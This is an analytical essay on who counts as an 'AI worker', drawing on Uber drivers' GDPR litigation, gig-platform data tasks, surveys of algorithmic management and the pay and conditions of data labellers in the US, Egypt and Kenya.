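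In October 2020 the British App Drivers & Couriers Union took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The drivers said that Uber's software had wrongly identified them as fraudsters and that the company had dismissed them without a proper hearing. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that the drivers presented more than 1,000 cases, some of them two years old. Individual drivers had complained to Uber much earlier, but the company had not accepted that they had been harmed. The main rulings concerned only a handful of drivers.

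The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exemption must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

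Losing one's income is clearly a significant effect, so the dispute was over the word "solely". If any human involvement were enough to avoid Article 22, a company could pay someone to click "approve" on everything the software recommended.

The drivers first succeeded in February 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court, in a separate case, ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and compensate them. The court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, and Uber later asked it to set the judgment aside, so the order is little evidence of how strong the drivers' argument was.

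In March 2021 the same court heard both sides in the union's main case and rejected the claim that the dismissals were automated. It accepted Uber's explanation that the software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that a specialist team then investigated and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement in dismissing drivers was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not given the drivers a chance to speak to the people reviewing their cases. The court held that the dismissals were automated decisions under Article 22 and ordered Uber to explain them. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers an adequate explanation, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

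The appeal ruling gave the drivers a right to an explanation, but not to their jobs. It also did not stop Uber from using software to look for fraud. The EU has since passed separate rules for platforms in its Platform Work Directive.

Drivers often have to guess whether a person or a program made a decision. The appeal court's finding helps with the classification because the court examined Uber's explanation and concluded that, for some dismissals, the program had in effect made the decision. But Article 22 doesn't apply only to workers. Someone whose online loan application software refuses can also invoke it, and that person isn't an AI worker.

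### What trips, routes and refusals teach a platform

Drivers have a stronger claim than loan applicants to count as AI workers if they help improve the system as well as obey it. They could do this without any extra work. Suppose an app predicts that a trip will take 12 minutes and it takes 17. The platform has an example with a known answer, like a labelled picture, and can use the five-minute error to improve its next prediction for that road at that time of day.

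Uber's engineers described such a system, DeepETA, in 2022. The company's mapping software first estimates the journey time, and a machine-learning model trained on past trips then corrects the estimate. Drivers don't have to report anything, because the app already records the start and finish of each trip.

Routes can be informative too. If many couriers ignore the suggested entrance to a building and walk round to the back, the map may be wrong. When the American delivery company DoorDash (2026) announced a new data business, it said it had spent more than a decade on problems such as finding the front door at a tricky address or checking whether a bakery was open on a holiday. It said the solutions had made its platform better for everyone. Its couriers were the people who went to these places, though DoorDash doesn't say how much of this work involved machine learning.

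A platform could learn what it has to pay from the trips drivers accept and refuse. If 40 per cent of drivers accept a certain trip for £6 and 80 per cent accept it for £8, software that learned this could offer £8 when a passenger is in a hurry and £6 when there is time to ask several drivers. Drivers who accept low offers would then help keep later offers low.

There is much less evidence for this last kind of learning. The study by Binns and colleagues lists the probability of a cancellation among the factors in Uber's dynamic prices. The obvious way to estimate that probability is from past cancellations by drivers and passengers, so it is reasonable to infer that drivers' behaviour affects prices. It is not publicly known whether Uber also uses refusals to find the lowest pay that drivers will accept.

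Casilli argues that Uber used data it had not paid for to adjust surge prices, train navigation systems and develop computer vision, and that data from drivers and couriers helped to train delivery drones and driverless cars. He considers driving, labelling and posting on social media forms of "digital labour", because platforms use the data from each to improve algorithms. His post refers readers to his book, *Waiting for Robots*, for the case and does not itself give evidence for each of these uses.

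Uber's plans for driverless cars make part of the claim easier to believe. CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars* reports that the company intends to fit outward-facing sensors to the cars of its fleet partners, which are businesses and individuals who own several cars and manage the drivers. The sensors will record roads, weather and rare events, such as a dustbin blowing into the street. Uber will share the data with companies developing driverless taxis and plans to charge for it eventually. S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors* adds that 500 such cars were due on the road in 2026, gathering data for companies including Waymo, Avride and WeRide.

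A driver in one of these cars would help train a possible replacement just by doing the job. But there may be too few cars for this to matter much. Zachary Greenberger, whose company Nexar sells tools for analysing driving data, told CBS News that Uber would need hundreds of thousands of sensors for the data to be useful. He also thought professional drivers were less likely than inexperienced ones to get into the strange situations that developers most want to see. Greenberger sells a competing product, but 500 cars is few compared with the 9.7 million drivers and couriers who used Uber each month at the end of 2025.

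The argument from data is well supported for arrival times and plausible for prices. For driverless driving, it applies only to certain cars. The argument covers many drivers, but how much they contribute depends on facts that the platforms mostly don't disclose.

### Drivers who do paid data work

Since 2025, some platforms have also paid drivers to produce data directly. Uber tried its "digital tasks" in India before announcing the American pilot in October 2025. Drivers can upload documents such as restaurant menus.

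The advertised pay was low per task, though not necessarily per minute. Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* describes screenshots from the launch showing $0.50 for a task of two to three minutes and $1 for one of one to three minutes. A driver who did such tasks without a break would earn $10 to $15 an hour at the first rate and $20 to $60 at the second. Uber said the screenshots did not represent real tasks. Task availability depends on what Uber's clients need, so a driver cannot count on an hour's worth of work.

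The buyers are clients of Uber AI Solutions, the company's data-labelling division. By June 2025 Uber was offering this service in 30 countries, mostly through a separate website for more complex work such as coding and translation. The driver app has simpler tasks that people can finish on a phone.

Many reports raised the question of whether drivers were training their own replacements. Uber told Axios that the tasks were unrelated to its robotaxi partnerships, such as the one with Waymo. In *Uber is paying drivers extra to train its AI models*, Lozo (2025) reports that a spokesperson also said the company would not use the data to develop driverless vehicles. Axios was sceptical, because Uber AI Solutions lists two developers of self-driving technology, Aurora and Tier IV, among its clients. The client list is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't contradict Uber. The division could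 sell one kind of data to Aurora and another to a company that makes translation software, and data such as a Spanish menu would be of little use in developing a driverless car.

Uber's assurance also covers only what drivers upload through digital tasks. It doesn't cover what sensors on a car record during a trip, which Uber openly gathers for its robotaxi partners. A driver worried about being replaced has more reason to think about the sensors than about the digital tasks.

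In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Uber launches data tasks as option for some U.S. drivers* (2025), Sachin Kansal, Uber's chief product officer, denied that the tasks were a response to driverless cars. He said Uber had hundreds of autonomous vehicles on its platform, compared with 8.5 to 9 million drivers, and that the tasks were meant to give drivers more ways to earn.

The scheme was still small six months later. In April 2026, Uber's *Introducing Digital Tasks* (2026) described it as a limited pilot for "select drivers and couriers" in the United States, who would see tasks only occasionally.

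DoorDash has gone further into physical work with "Tasks", which it introduced in March 2026, some in its normal courier app and others in a separate pilot app. *DoorDash's New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (Lung, 2026) describes one in which the worker wears a camera pointed at their hands, scrubs at least five dishes and holds each clean one still for a few seconds before starting the next. Robotics companies could use such footage to teach machines to recognise objects. Other workers film themselves folding clothes or record an unscripted conversation in Spanish.

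DoorDash uses the recordings to evaluate its own AI models and those of partners in retail, insurance, hospitality and technology. It shows workers the pay before they accept a task and says the amount depends on effort and complexity. At launch, Tasks was available only in parts of the United States. DoorDash left out California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle, which regulate gig work more tightly, and planned to expand to other countries. Lung adds that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, had done something similar.

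DoorDash said that couriers had completed more than two million tasks since 2024, but that count includes jobs other than AI training, such as photographing a hotel entrance so that the next courier can find it. Under the definition, a person who films their hands for a robotics company feeds data into an AI system, but a person who photographs a burger for a restaurant's menu does so only if someone also uses the picture for training.

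Some tasks help a machine on the spot. DoorDash has paid couriers to close the doors of Waymo's driverless taxis, and it also pays them to load its own delivery robot, Dot. Gil (2026) reports in *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots* that Devena Bybee, a courier in Arizona, drove about two miles to a restaurant in July 2026, collected an order and put it inside a robot in the car park. The job took about five minutes and paid roughly $5.

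These jobs seem to fit the human-labour clause, but imperfectly, because that clause concerns gaps in a system's intelligence. Dot needs Bybee because it has no arms, not because it cannot understand the order. She also had to photograph each step. If DoorDash used those pictures to train a robot that could load itself, she would count under the data clause instead.

A driver who is paid to record speech for a model counts as an AI worker for the same reason as any other data labeller, not because of the driving. Such tasks therefore can't explain why the millions of drivers who don't do them should count.

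### Is being managed by a system the same as helping to make it?

The main objection to including those drivers under the control clause is that being controlled by an AI system is different from helping to make one, as labellers do.

One reply is that a platform's system learns from the people it manages, so being managed by the system and training it are not separate. Chinese delivery platforms are a strong example. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's account of the couriers' complaints relies on a 2020 investigation by the magazine *Renwu*, which also quoted Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Sun explained that couriers hurried to avoid being late, and their faster deliveries became data for the algorithm, which then cut the time allowed again. Couriers who rode the wrong way down a street to meet a deadline were therefore helping to shorten later deadlines.

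If Sun is right, couriers unintentionally helped make the system that managed them, and they would have been better off if it had learned less. Her account is based on research among couriers rather than on the platforms' code, but it fits how models learn from past trips. A model trained on delivery times can't distinguish safe quick deliveries from unsafe ones without safety data.

The reply has two weaknesses. It applies only if the system learns, so it excludes a driver whose pay comes from a fixed formula. It also covers too many people, because platforms learn about prices when a passenger cancels after seeing a high one, yet passengers don't count as AI workers. The driver's contract is a good reason to treat drivers and passengers differently, but it concerns employment, not how much each contributes to the AI.

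One driver's trips make no noticeable difference to a model trained on millions, but the same is true of most individual labels, and a labeller is still an AI worker even when thousands of others do the same job. A better distinction is that labellers are paid to exercise judgement about the data, whereas drivers mostly produce it while doing something else. This is still a matter of degree, since a courier who ignores the map and finds the right door corrects the system just as someone who fixes a label does.

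The control clause is therefore easier to defend if the question is who discovers that an AI system is doing harm. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan ask that question, and they argue that the people a system manages are often the first to find out. The couriers knew about the one-way streets because they had to ride down them, and they would have known even if the software had learned nothing from their trips.

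## Where does the category end, and how many people are in it?

Software also sets shifts and assigns tasks in factories and hospitals. If this kind of control makes a driver an AI worker, it may make tens of millions of other people AI workers too. The data clause has a similar problem, because almost everyone who uses the internet produces data that an AI system could learn from.

### Filmed housework, clicks and scraped text

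People who film their own chores for money are the easiest case. Robot developers need examples of physical work, and some now pay for them. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, pays people to record everyday tasks for its AI models. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, launched a worldwide platform for such jobs in November 2026. Contributors wear a small camera on the head, chest or wrist. Some clients ask for wrist footage because a head camera can miss the moment when a hand touches an object.

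These people and the couriers who film chores for DoorDash are paid to feed data into an AI system, so they are trainers. That seems right, even though they don't label anything. Memories.ai uses AI models to label the actions in its footage, but still needs people to review the difficult cases.

The company says its network recorded more than a million hours of video in the platform's first month of testing. That would take about 6,000 people filming full time, or about 19,000 filming 12.3 hours a week, the average among workers surveyed for *Data Work in Egypt*.

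The definition works less well when an employer sells the footage. Suppose a restaurant asks a cook to wear a camera during an ordinary shift and sells the video to a robotics company. The cook does the same thing as a Memories.ai contributor, but fails the employment test if the restaurant neither produces nor uses AI. This looks like an oversight, which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan could fix by including institutions that supply data to AI developers.

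Clicks are harder to classify. Someone who likes a video provides training data for the site's recommendation software, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan exclude consumers. *Data Work in Egypt*, however, lists paid likes, views and comments among the tasks available online, and counts them as data work because they produce data that trains ranking and advertising systems. If the platform paying for the like uses AI, the person who clicks is a trainer, while a fan who clicks on the same video is not. Yet the fan's click is probably more useful for training, since a paid like gives the software false data about what people enjoy.

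A novelist whose book an AI developer copied from the internet has no contract with the developer and so is not an AI worker. This is plausible, because the novelist wrote for readers and has no working relationship with the developer. A journalist is a closer case if the newspaper uses AI and sells its archive to a developer. The journalist then passes the employment test, so the answer depends on whether the journalist or the publisher "feeds" the data into the system. It seems to be the publisher, since the journalist's job is the same whether or not anyone buys the archive.

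Payment doesn't always settle who counts as an AI worker. *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan by Shutterstock, a picture library, to sell AI-generated images and compensate the artists whose work helped train the model. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's examples of trainers include workers who are "reimbursed for the data they provide", which could cover these artists. But the money would be more like a royalty than a wage, because the artists had already made the pictures for another purpose. It would be clearer to ask whether someone is paid to do work that involves the system.

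### Should data count as labour?

Some economists and computer scientists think consumers' data should count as labour too. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that technology companies treat data as free and neglect the users who create it. Users then have little incentive to provide good data, the gains go to relatively few people, and fears of automation grow. For example, someone who uses a free translation app has little reason to spend ten minutes correcting its mistakes, even if doing so would be valuable to the company.

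The paper partly blames "monopsonists", buyers with so little competition that they can keep the price low, in this case at nothing. It proposes more competition, regulation and a labour movement for people who produce data. Two of its co-authors, Lanier and Weyl, add that paying for data might give people an income and a sense of purpose if robots displace many traditional jobs.

Li and colleagues define data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The definition covers editing Wikipedia, posting on Reddit and clicking on search results. They estimate that hundreds of millions of people do such work for AI companies without pay.

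A telephone survey of 70,316 people across the EU suggests how many people this could include. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 72 per cent had produced something in the previous year to share online with people beyond their family and close friends. The figure excludes people who only read, watched or clicked, so the full definition of data labour would cover even more.

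Supporters of this view can object that the payment test is circular. Companies don't pay users, so users don't count as workers, and because they don't count as workers, few people think they should be paid. Unpaid housework is still work, and producing data without pay could be too.

This is a good objection to using the test to decide who deserves money. But Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's theory is about complaints at work, and someone using a search engine has no manager to complain to and no wage to lose. A data labeller may risk a lot by complaining. Three-quarters of the respondents in *Data Work in Egypt* depended on platforms to pay their bills, and one recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned.

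Li and colleagues distinguish between kinds of data labour by asking, among other things, whether people know that a company is capturing their data, whether they know what the company will use it for, and whether producing it is part of their job. Paid labellers may know no more about the eventual use than a Reddit user does. The clearest difference is that labellers earn part of their living from the work.

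Users can also put pressure on AI companies. The same team found that people who withhold their data in a "data strike" can make a system perform worse, especially if they target a particular feature. If the ability to apply such pressure made someone an AI worker, organised users would have a claim to be counted. Keeping the payment test is reasonable for a theory about workplaces, but unpaid users may still deserve a share of the profits.

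### How many people does software manage?

If the category includes drivers, it is hard to exclude warehouse staff. Software that chooses the next shelf a worker must visit and sets a deadline for getting there controls the work much as a delivery app controls a courier's. The warehouse worker may have less freedom than the courier, who can at least log off. The control clause covers both if the software is AI.

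In a call centre, it matters whether the software controls people or only monitors them. Software that scores an agent's tone of voice and sends the score to a supervisor leaves the decision to the supervisor. If it also uses the score to assign calls or set a bonus, it is controlling the work. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to its *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), 55 per cent of American firms use software to monitor workers' conversations, compared with 6 per cent in the European countries surveyed and 8 per cent in Japan.

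The same survey shows how broad the control clause could be. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent said yes. The share averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan. If every worker in such a firm counted, and the managers' answers were representative of the whole workforce, about 144 million of America's roughly 160 million workers would be AI workers, which would make the term of little use.

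That calculation greatly overstates the problem. A firm counts as a user even if only one department uses the tool. The OECD also includes software that isn't AI and tools that only collect data about workers, so an electronic time clock could qualify. In its notes, the OECD attributes the high figures to this broad definition. Desmarais (2025) cites a study for the European Commission which found that only a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

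Surveys of workers are more useful here because they count people instead of firms. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that software automatically allocates working time for 24 per cent of EU workers, or about 48 million people if the EU has 200 million workers. The Joint Research Centre's summary of the survey, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), reports that 21 per cent have tasks allocated automatically. In an American survey described in Tech Policy Press' *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*, nearly 40 per cent of workers said that algorithms assigned their tasks or schedules, which would be about 64 million people.

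Neither survey establishes how much of this software is AI, but the objection doesn't depend on a precise answer. If AI sets the schedules of only one in ten of the EU workers who are scheduled automatically, that is still 4.8 million people, or 2.4 per cent of the workforce. People with the technical skills to build AI make up about 0.3 per cent of employment in rich countries, so the workers scheduled by AI would outnumber them by eight to one. The two groups would be equal in size only if AI set the schedules of about one in 80 of the automatically scheduled workers.

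One reply is that "control" should mean more than getting a rota from a computer. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of EU workers were subject to all the main forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management. Another 7 per cent, many of them in transport, logistics and mining, had software that tracked their location and directed their work. Both groups reported more stress and less autonomy, and these differences remained after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Office workers whose computer use was monitored and whose performance was scored by software were not clearly worse off in these ways.

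This supports a stricter reading of the control clause, under which up to 9 per cent of EU workers, or 18 million people, could qualify. The survey can't show that the software caused the stress, and some of the software may not be AI. Still, the workers who qualify under the stricter reading are more likely to have something to report.

A better reply is that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's theory, unlike their definition, leaves out workplaces that only use AI, such as a shop that rents scheduling software. This matters in practice because a courier who complains to a platform reaches the company that can rewrite the app, whereas a shop assistant's manager may only be able to pass the complaint to a supplier.

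The drawback is that two warehouse workers could do identical jobs under identical software, and the theory would apply only to the one whose employer had built the software. That is acceptable in a theory about how complaints reach the people who can act on them, but it would be a poor way to decide who needs protection from the software.

### Narrower definitions

Governments usually count AI workers to find out whether they have enough people to build AI. In *The Supply, Demand, and Characteristics of the AI Workforce across OECD Countries*, Green and Lamby (2023) include only workers with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems. They estimate the share of each occupation that needs these skills from online job advertisements, then multiply it by the number of people in that occupation. For example, if 10 per cent of advertisements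 for statisticians asked for AI skills, 5,000 of a country's 50,000 statisticians would count as AI workers.

By this method, the AI workforce was about 0.3 per cent of employment in 2019, a share that had almost tripled in less than a decade. Over 60 per cent had a degree or similar qualification, and almost half were in the top fifth of earners. Education alone doesn't separate these workers from data labellers. In *Data Work in Egypt*, 70 per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, but they earned an average of $1.22 an hour.

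The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has narrowed its definition of an AI worker. It used to count everyone in selected occupations, which would now give nearly 28 million American workers. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) instead count jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI, and arrive at 519,000. They trained software to recognise such jobs from the duties described in advertisements. Only 52 per cent of advertisements for data scientists qualified, so the new method counts about half of data scientists.

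The new definition is also narrower than Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition of a designer. CSET includes a project manager on a technical AI team but excludes a cloud database administrator, whom Nedzhvetskaya and Tan could count as a designer if the database is part of an AI system's infrastructure. CSET's definition doesn't explicitly exclude labellers, but few are likely to be counted because the method relies on job advertisements and online career profiles, which are poor sources for finding someone who tags pictures on a platform for an hour.

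*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) took a broader view. It called for an "all-encompassing" AI workforce, counted annotators as AI technicians, and proposed training engineers and technicians through community colleges, certificates and online degrees. This approach recognises labelling as skilled technical work, but it gives no reason to include drivers, because being managed by AI requires no training in it.

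### The count under each definition

The table converts the European percentages into numbers by assuming 200 million workers, and the American ones by assuming 160 million.

| Who counts | Place and date | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the skills to build AI | OECD countries, 2019 | About 0.3% of employment | Old data, inferred from job advertisements |
| People in AI development jobs | United States, March 2026 | 519,000 | Assumes existing jobs resemble advertised ones |
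| Everyone in selected AI-related occupations | United States, 2026 | Nearly 28 million | Includes many people who do no AI work |
| Online data workers | Worldwide | Probably millions | No reliable count |
| People with any income from platforms | EU, 2024–25 | 2.9%, or 5.8 million | Includes work unrelated to AI |
| Workers under all main forms of software monitoring and management | EU, 2024–25 | 2%, or 4 million | Software may not be AI |
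| Workers whose hours software allocates | EU, 2024–25 | 24%, or 48 million | Software may not be AI |
| Workers whose tasks or schedules algorithms assign | United States | Nearly 40%, or 64 million | Self-reported, and software may not be AI |
| People who share content online | EU, 2024–25 | About 72% of those surveyed | Unknown how much of it trains AI |

The figure for online data workers is the least reliable. *Data Work in Egypt* cites a World Bank estimate that online gig work provides income for millions of people, but that includes work unrelated to AI. Adding up the accounts on each platform instead would count workers several times, because they often move between platforms.

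The figure for platform workers is also easy to misread, because only about a fifth of them relied on platforms for their main job, according to Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues. The rest include students and people with another job who may do only a few hours of platform work a month.

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. Many online workers both produce data and work under software that manages them. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarises a European survey of people who work remotely through platforms. It reports that three-quarters experienced constant time tracking and half had their screens monitored. A labeller among them could count under both the data clause and the control clause.

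Trainers almost certainly outnumber designers even if the control clause covers only gig platforms. Uber's 9.7 million drivers and couriers alone outnumber the people in American AI development jobs by almost 19 to one.

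## Does the line between designers and trainers hold?

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's two names suggest that one group designs AI systems and the other only supplies them with data or follows their instructions. Sareeta Amrute, an anthropologist who studies programmers, had already objected to this kind of division. Her paper *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects* (2019) argues that accounts of algorithms should include digital labourers, who should be "counted among the designers". On this view, a woman in Hyderabad who compares two selfies for Uber's identity check helps determine what the check does, and giving her a separate name from the designers hides her contribution.

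Amrute gives a fuller reason in an essay on her fieldwork with Indian programmers in Berlin. Coding is labour, she writes, and much of it is repetitive. It also depends on the labour of others, including content moderators, customer support staff, cleaners and cooks. If engineers and executives think of coding as special, they find it easier to separate a technical problem from its effects on communities, and to forget the people whose work made the solution possible. Amrute would rather see programmers as part of a larger circle of workers who might decide together what their labour is for.

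The argument works better for labellers than for cooks. The preferences of InstructGPT's contractors changed what the model did, so if designing a system means shaping its behaviour, those contractors were designing one. A cook's lunches may be essential to the company, but they do not change what a model does.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite Amrute's article and accept its criticism, but they keep the terms "designer" and "trainer" because the division reflects differences in power. They argue that the labour market values designers more highly and that employers treat them accordingly. In many workplaces the division also follows older inequalities of class, race, gender and nationality.

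This reply turns a question of definition into one that evidence can help answer. If Nedzhvetskaya and Tan are right, trainers should have worse pay, contracts and job security than designers, and the division should predict these differences better than employment status or nationality does. Close control by software is not evidence for the division, though, because the control clause already makes it part of the definition of a trainer.

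### Data workers in three countries

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is a study of data workers in the United States. The union organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people who rate, label, write or moderate material for AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, which sell this labour to technology companies.

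The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they worked every week. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care. The hourly figure leaves out time that many suppliers don't pay for. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent received any pay for waiting. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns $435 for 37 hours, which is $11.76 an hour.

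These aren't national averages, because the researchers found respondents through social media and networks of workers, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer a union's survey. One interviewee, Kirn Gill II, rates Google search results for Telus. He earned $14 an hour in Missouri, 25 cents above the state's minimum wage, and expected to lose the job when the minimum rose to $15.

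At the other extreme, AWU-CWA and TechEquity mention engineers who have received offers worth millions of dollars. A package of $2 million a year is about 88 times the median respondent's income. But only a few top engineers get such offers, and slightly more than half of the AI workforce that Green and Lamby counted in 2019 was outside the top fifth of earners.

Data workers earn far less in Egypt. *Data Work in Egypt* draws on 639 complete responses to a questionnaire posted as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, in 2024. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, while the national minimum wage was about $147.

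That comparison makes the hourly pay look worse than it is, because respondents averaged only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Their $1.22 an hour was slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01. At that rate, a person could reach the monthly minimum wage in about 120 hours, or 28 a week. But that much work is hard to find because tasks arrive irregularly, and the largest group of respondents had extremely volatile earnings over three months. Payment can also be slow. One worker said that Clickworker held payments from Microsoft's task platform for 39 days before sending them to PayPal.

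The recent evidence from Kenya is journalism. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that data labellers there often earn just a few dollars a day. One labeller, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day describing each frame of pornographic videos. He then worked a second job as the hidden human behind AI sex chatbots, where an algorithm assigned his personas. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and now helps to lead an association of labellers. Koebler's Uber driver in Nairobi was also a labeller, so she trained AI in both jobs.

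Asia's account shows how harmful the work can be, but not how many labellers suffer as he did. All three sources also concentrate on lower-paid trainers. They fit Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's reply, since these trainers are clearly worse off than a well-paid engineer, but they don't establish that this is because of the kind of work trainers do.

### Why some people want this work

Many data workers want to keep their jobs. American respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, particularly when illness, disability or caring for a child made other jobs difficult. A rater on Google projects had caught COVID three times in a previous job on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and went back to online work to avoid catching it again. A mother in Pennsylvania evaluated content for Telus while her daughter played and napped, because she couldn't afford childcare. In Egypt,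 83 per cent of respondents gave financial necessity as their primary motive, but a preference for working at home was also among the main ones.

Not every data worker, therefore, is just waiting for a better job. For a person who cannot travel to an office, $15 an hour at home may be better than $20 elsewhere. But the flexibility has limits. In the American survey, 85 per cent said their employers expected them to be on call when no tasks were available. Only three of the 42 respondents with disabilities who answered a question about adjustments at work had one.

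Flexible hours don't require low pay either. Many programmers also work from home, and their employers usually keep paying them between tasks. One Telus worker in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of the workers' complaints.

### The same task on different terms

Comparing people who do the same work on different terms is one way to separate the effect of the task from that of the contract. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's AI, nearly allows this comparison because it employs some workers directly and gets others from at least seven staffing firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that these firms often hire people as temporary staff without paid holidays, or as contractors without even sick pay. That difference in benefits can't be due to the task.

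Employment status doesn't explain hourly pay nearly as well. In the American survey, the median hourly wage was $21 for full-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees. If contractor status were the main cause of low pay, contractors should have earned the least.

The contractors' figure comes from only 21 people, and their jobs may have been more specialised. More than half of the contractors also received no pay for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees. A contractor who spends one unpaid hour in training for every nine paid hours earns $18.45 an hour instead of $20.50, which is still well above what the part-time employee earns.

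A worldwide survey by Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, found that platform workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better. Silva reports this finding in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an article for the research organisation SOMO.

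Many Egyptian workers suspected this. One told a focus group that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. One worker's estimate can't establish a gap that large, but Fairwork's comparison makes some gap likely. The task is the same and the platforms treat workers in both places as independent contractors, so neither the work nor employment status can explain the gap. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan mention nationality as an inequality that the division between designers and trainers reflects, but here it divides trainers from one another.

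Job security depends heavily on the client. Silva identified 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A company with 15 suppliers can drop one without much trouble, while a supplier may get a fifth or more of its revenue from a single client.

In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale AI's income, quickly said it would stop using the company, and other clients left. A month later, Scale AI announced that it was cutting 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors. It told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to the earnings or opportunities of its "contributors", its term for the people who do its tasks. Whatever caused the cuts, being a full-time employee of a supplier did not protect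 those 200 people.

The chain of suppliers also helps keep the work secret. Amazon checks whether the employees of data companies on its cloud marketplace sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks their working conditions. The agreements can make it harder for workers to find a better job. An American rater complained of being unable to describe the work in any detail on a CV.

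### Experts who write the tests

Not all trainers are poorly paid. Mercor, the company that recruited Katya, places doctors, lawyers and social workers in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor advertisement for financial advisers to check how an AI model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's tolerance for risk and plans retirement withdrawals. These experts supply judgements a model can learn from so, like the Egyptian workers, they are trainers under the data clause.

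| Trainers | Pay per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian platform workers | $1.22 | Survey average |
| American data workers | $15 | Survey median |
| Copywriters recruited for Mercor | From $45 | Advertised |
| Financial advisers recruited by Mercor | $90 to $150 | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised |

The highest rate is more than 300 times the lowest, so knowing that someone is a trainer reveals very little about their hourly pay. Contractor status doesn't explain the difference either, because Mercor's experts and the Egyptian workers are both independent contractors. Pay seems more likely to depend on how scarce the person's skill is, provided that the client uses that skill. One American data worker with a PhD said that a company had recruited biologists and then given most of them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

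However, advertised rates don't show how much contractors actually earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. A financial adviser on $90 an hour would earn that in an hour and a half. Pay probably varies widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who made about as much from an hour of data work as another contractor did in a week.

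Expert trainers can be expensive to hire and still have insecure work. The Chinese feature about Katya originated in Dzieza's reporting for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, and almost all of those who discussed Mercor said that its projects became more demanding while the time allowed and the pay fell. Katya's third project resembled her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find requests the model couldn't handle.

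Another Mercor worker, Chris, had written episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers started drafting them with ChatGPT. At Mercor, software recorded his working time to the second and tracked what he did on his computer, and he could lose pay for time it flagged as unproductive. He saw colleagues disappear from the project after exceeding the time limits, so he began to switch the software off and finish tasks for free. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating. In Chris's case it made the record less accurate, because his unpaid hours didn't appear in it.

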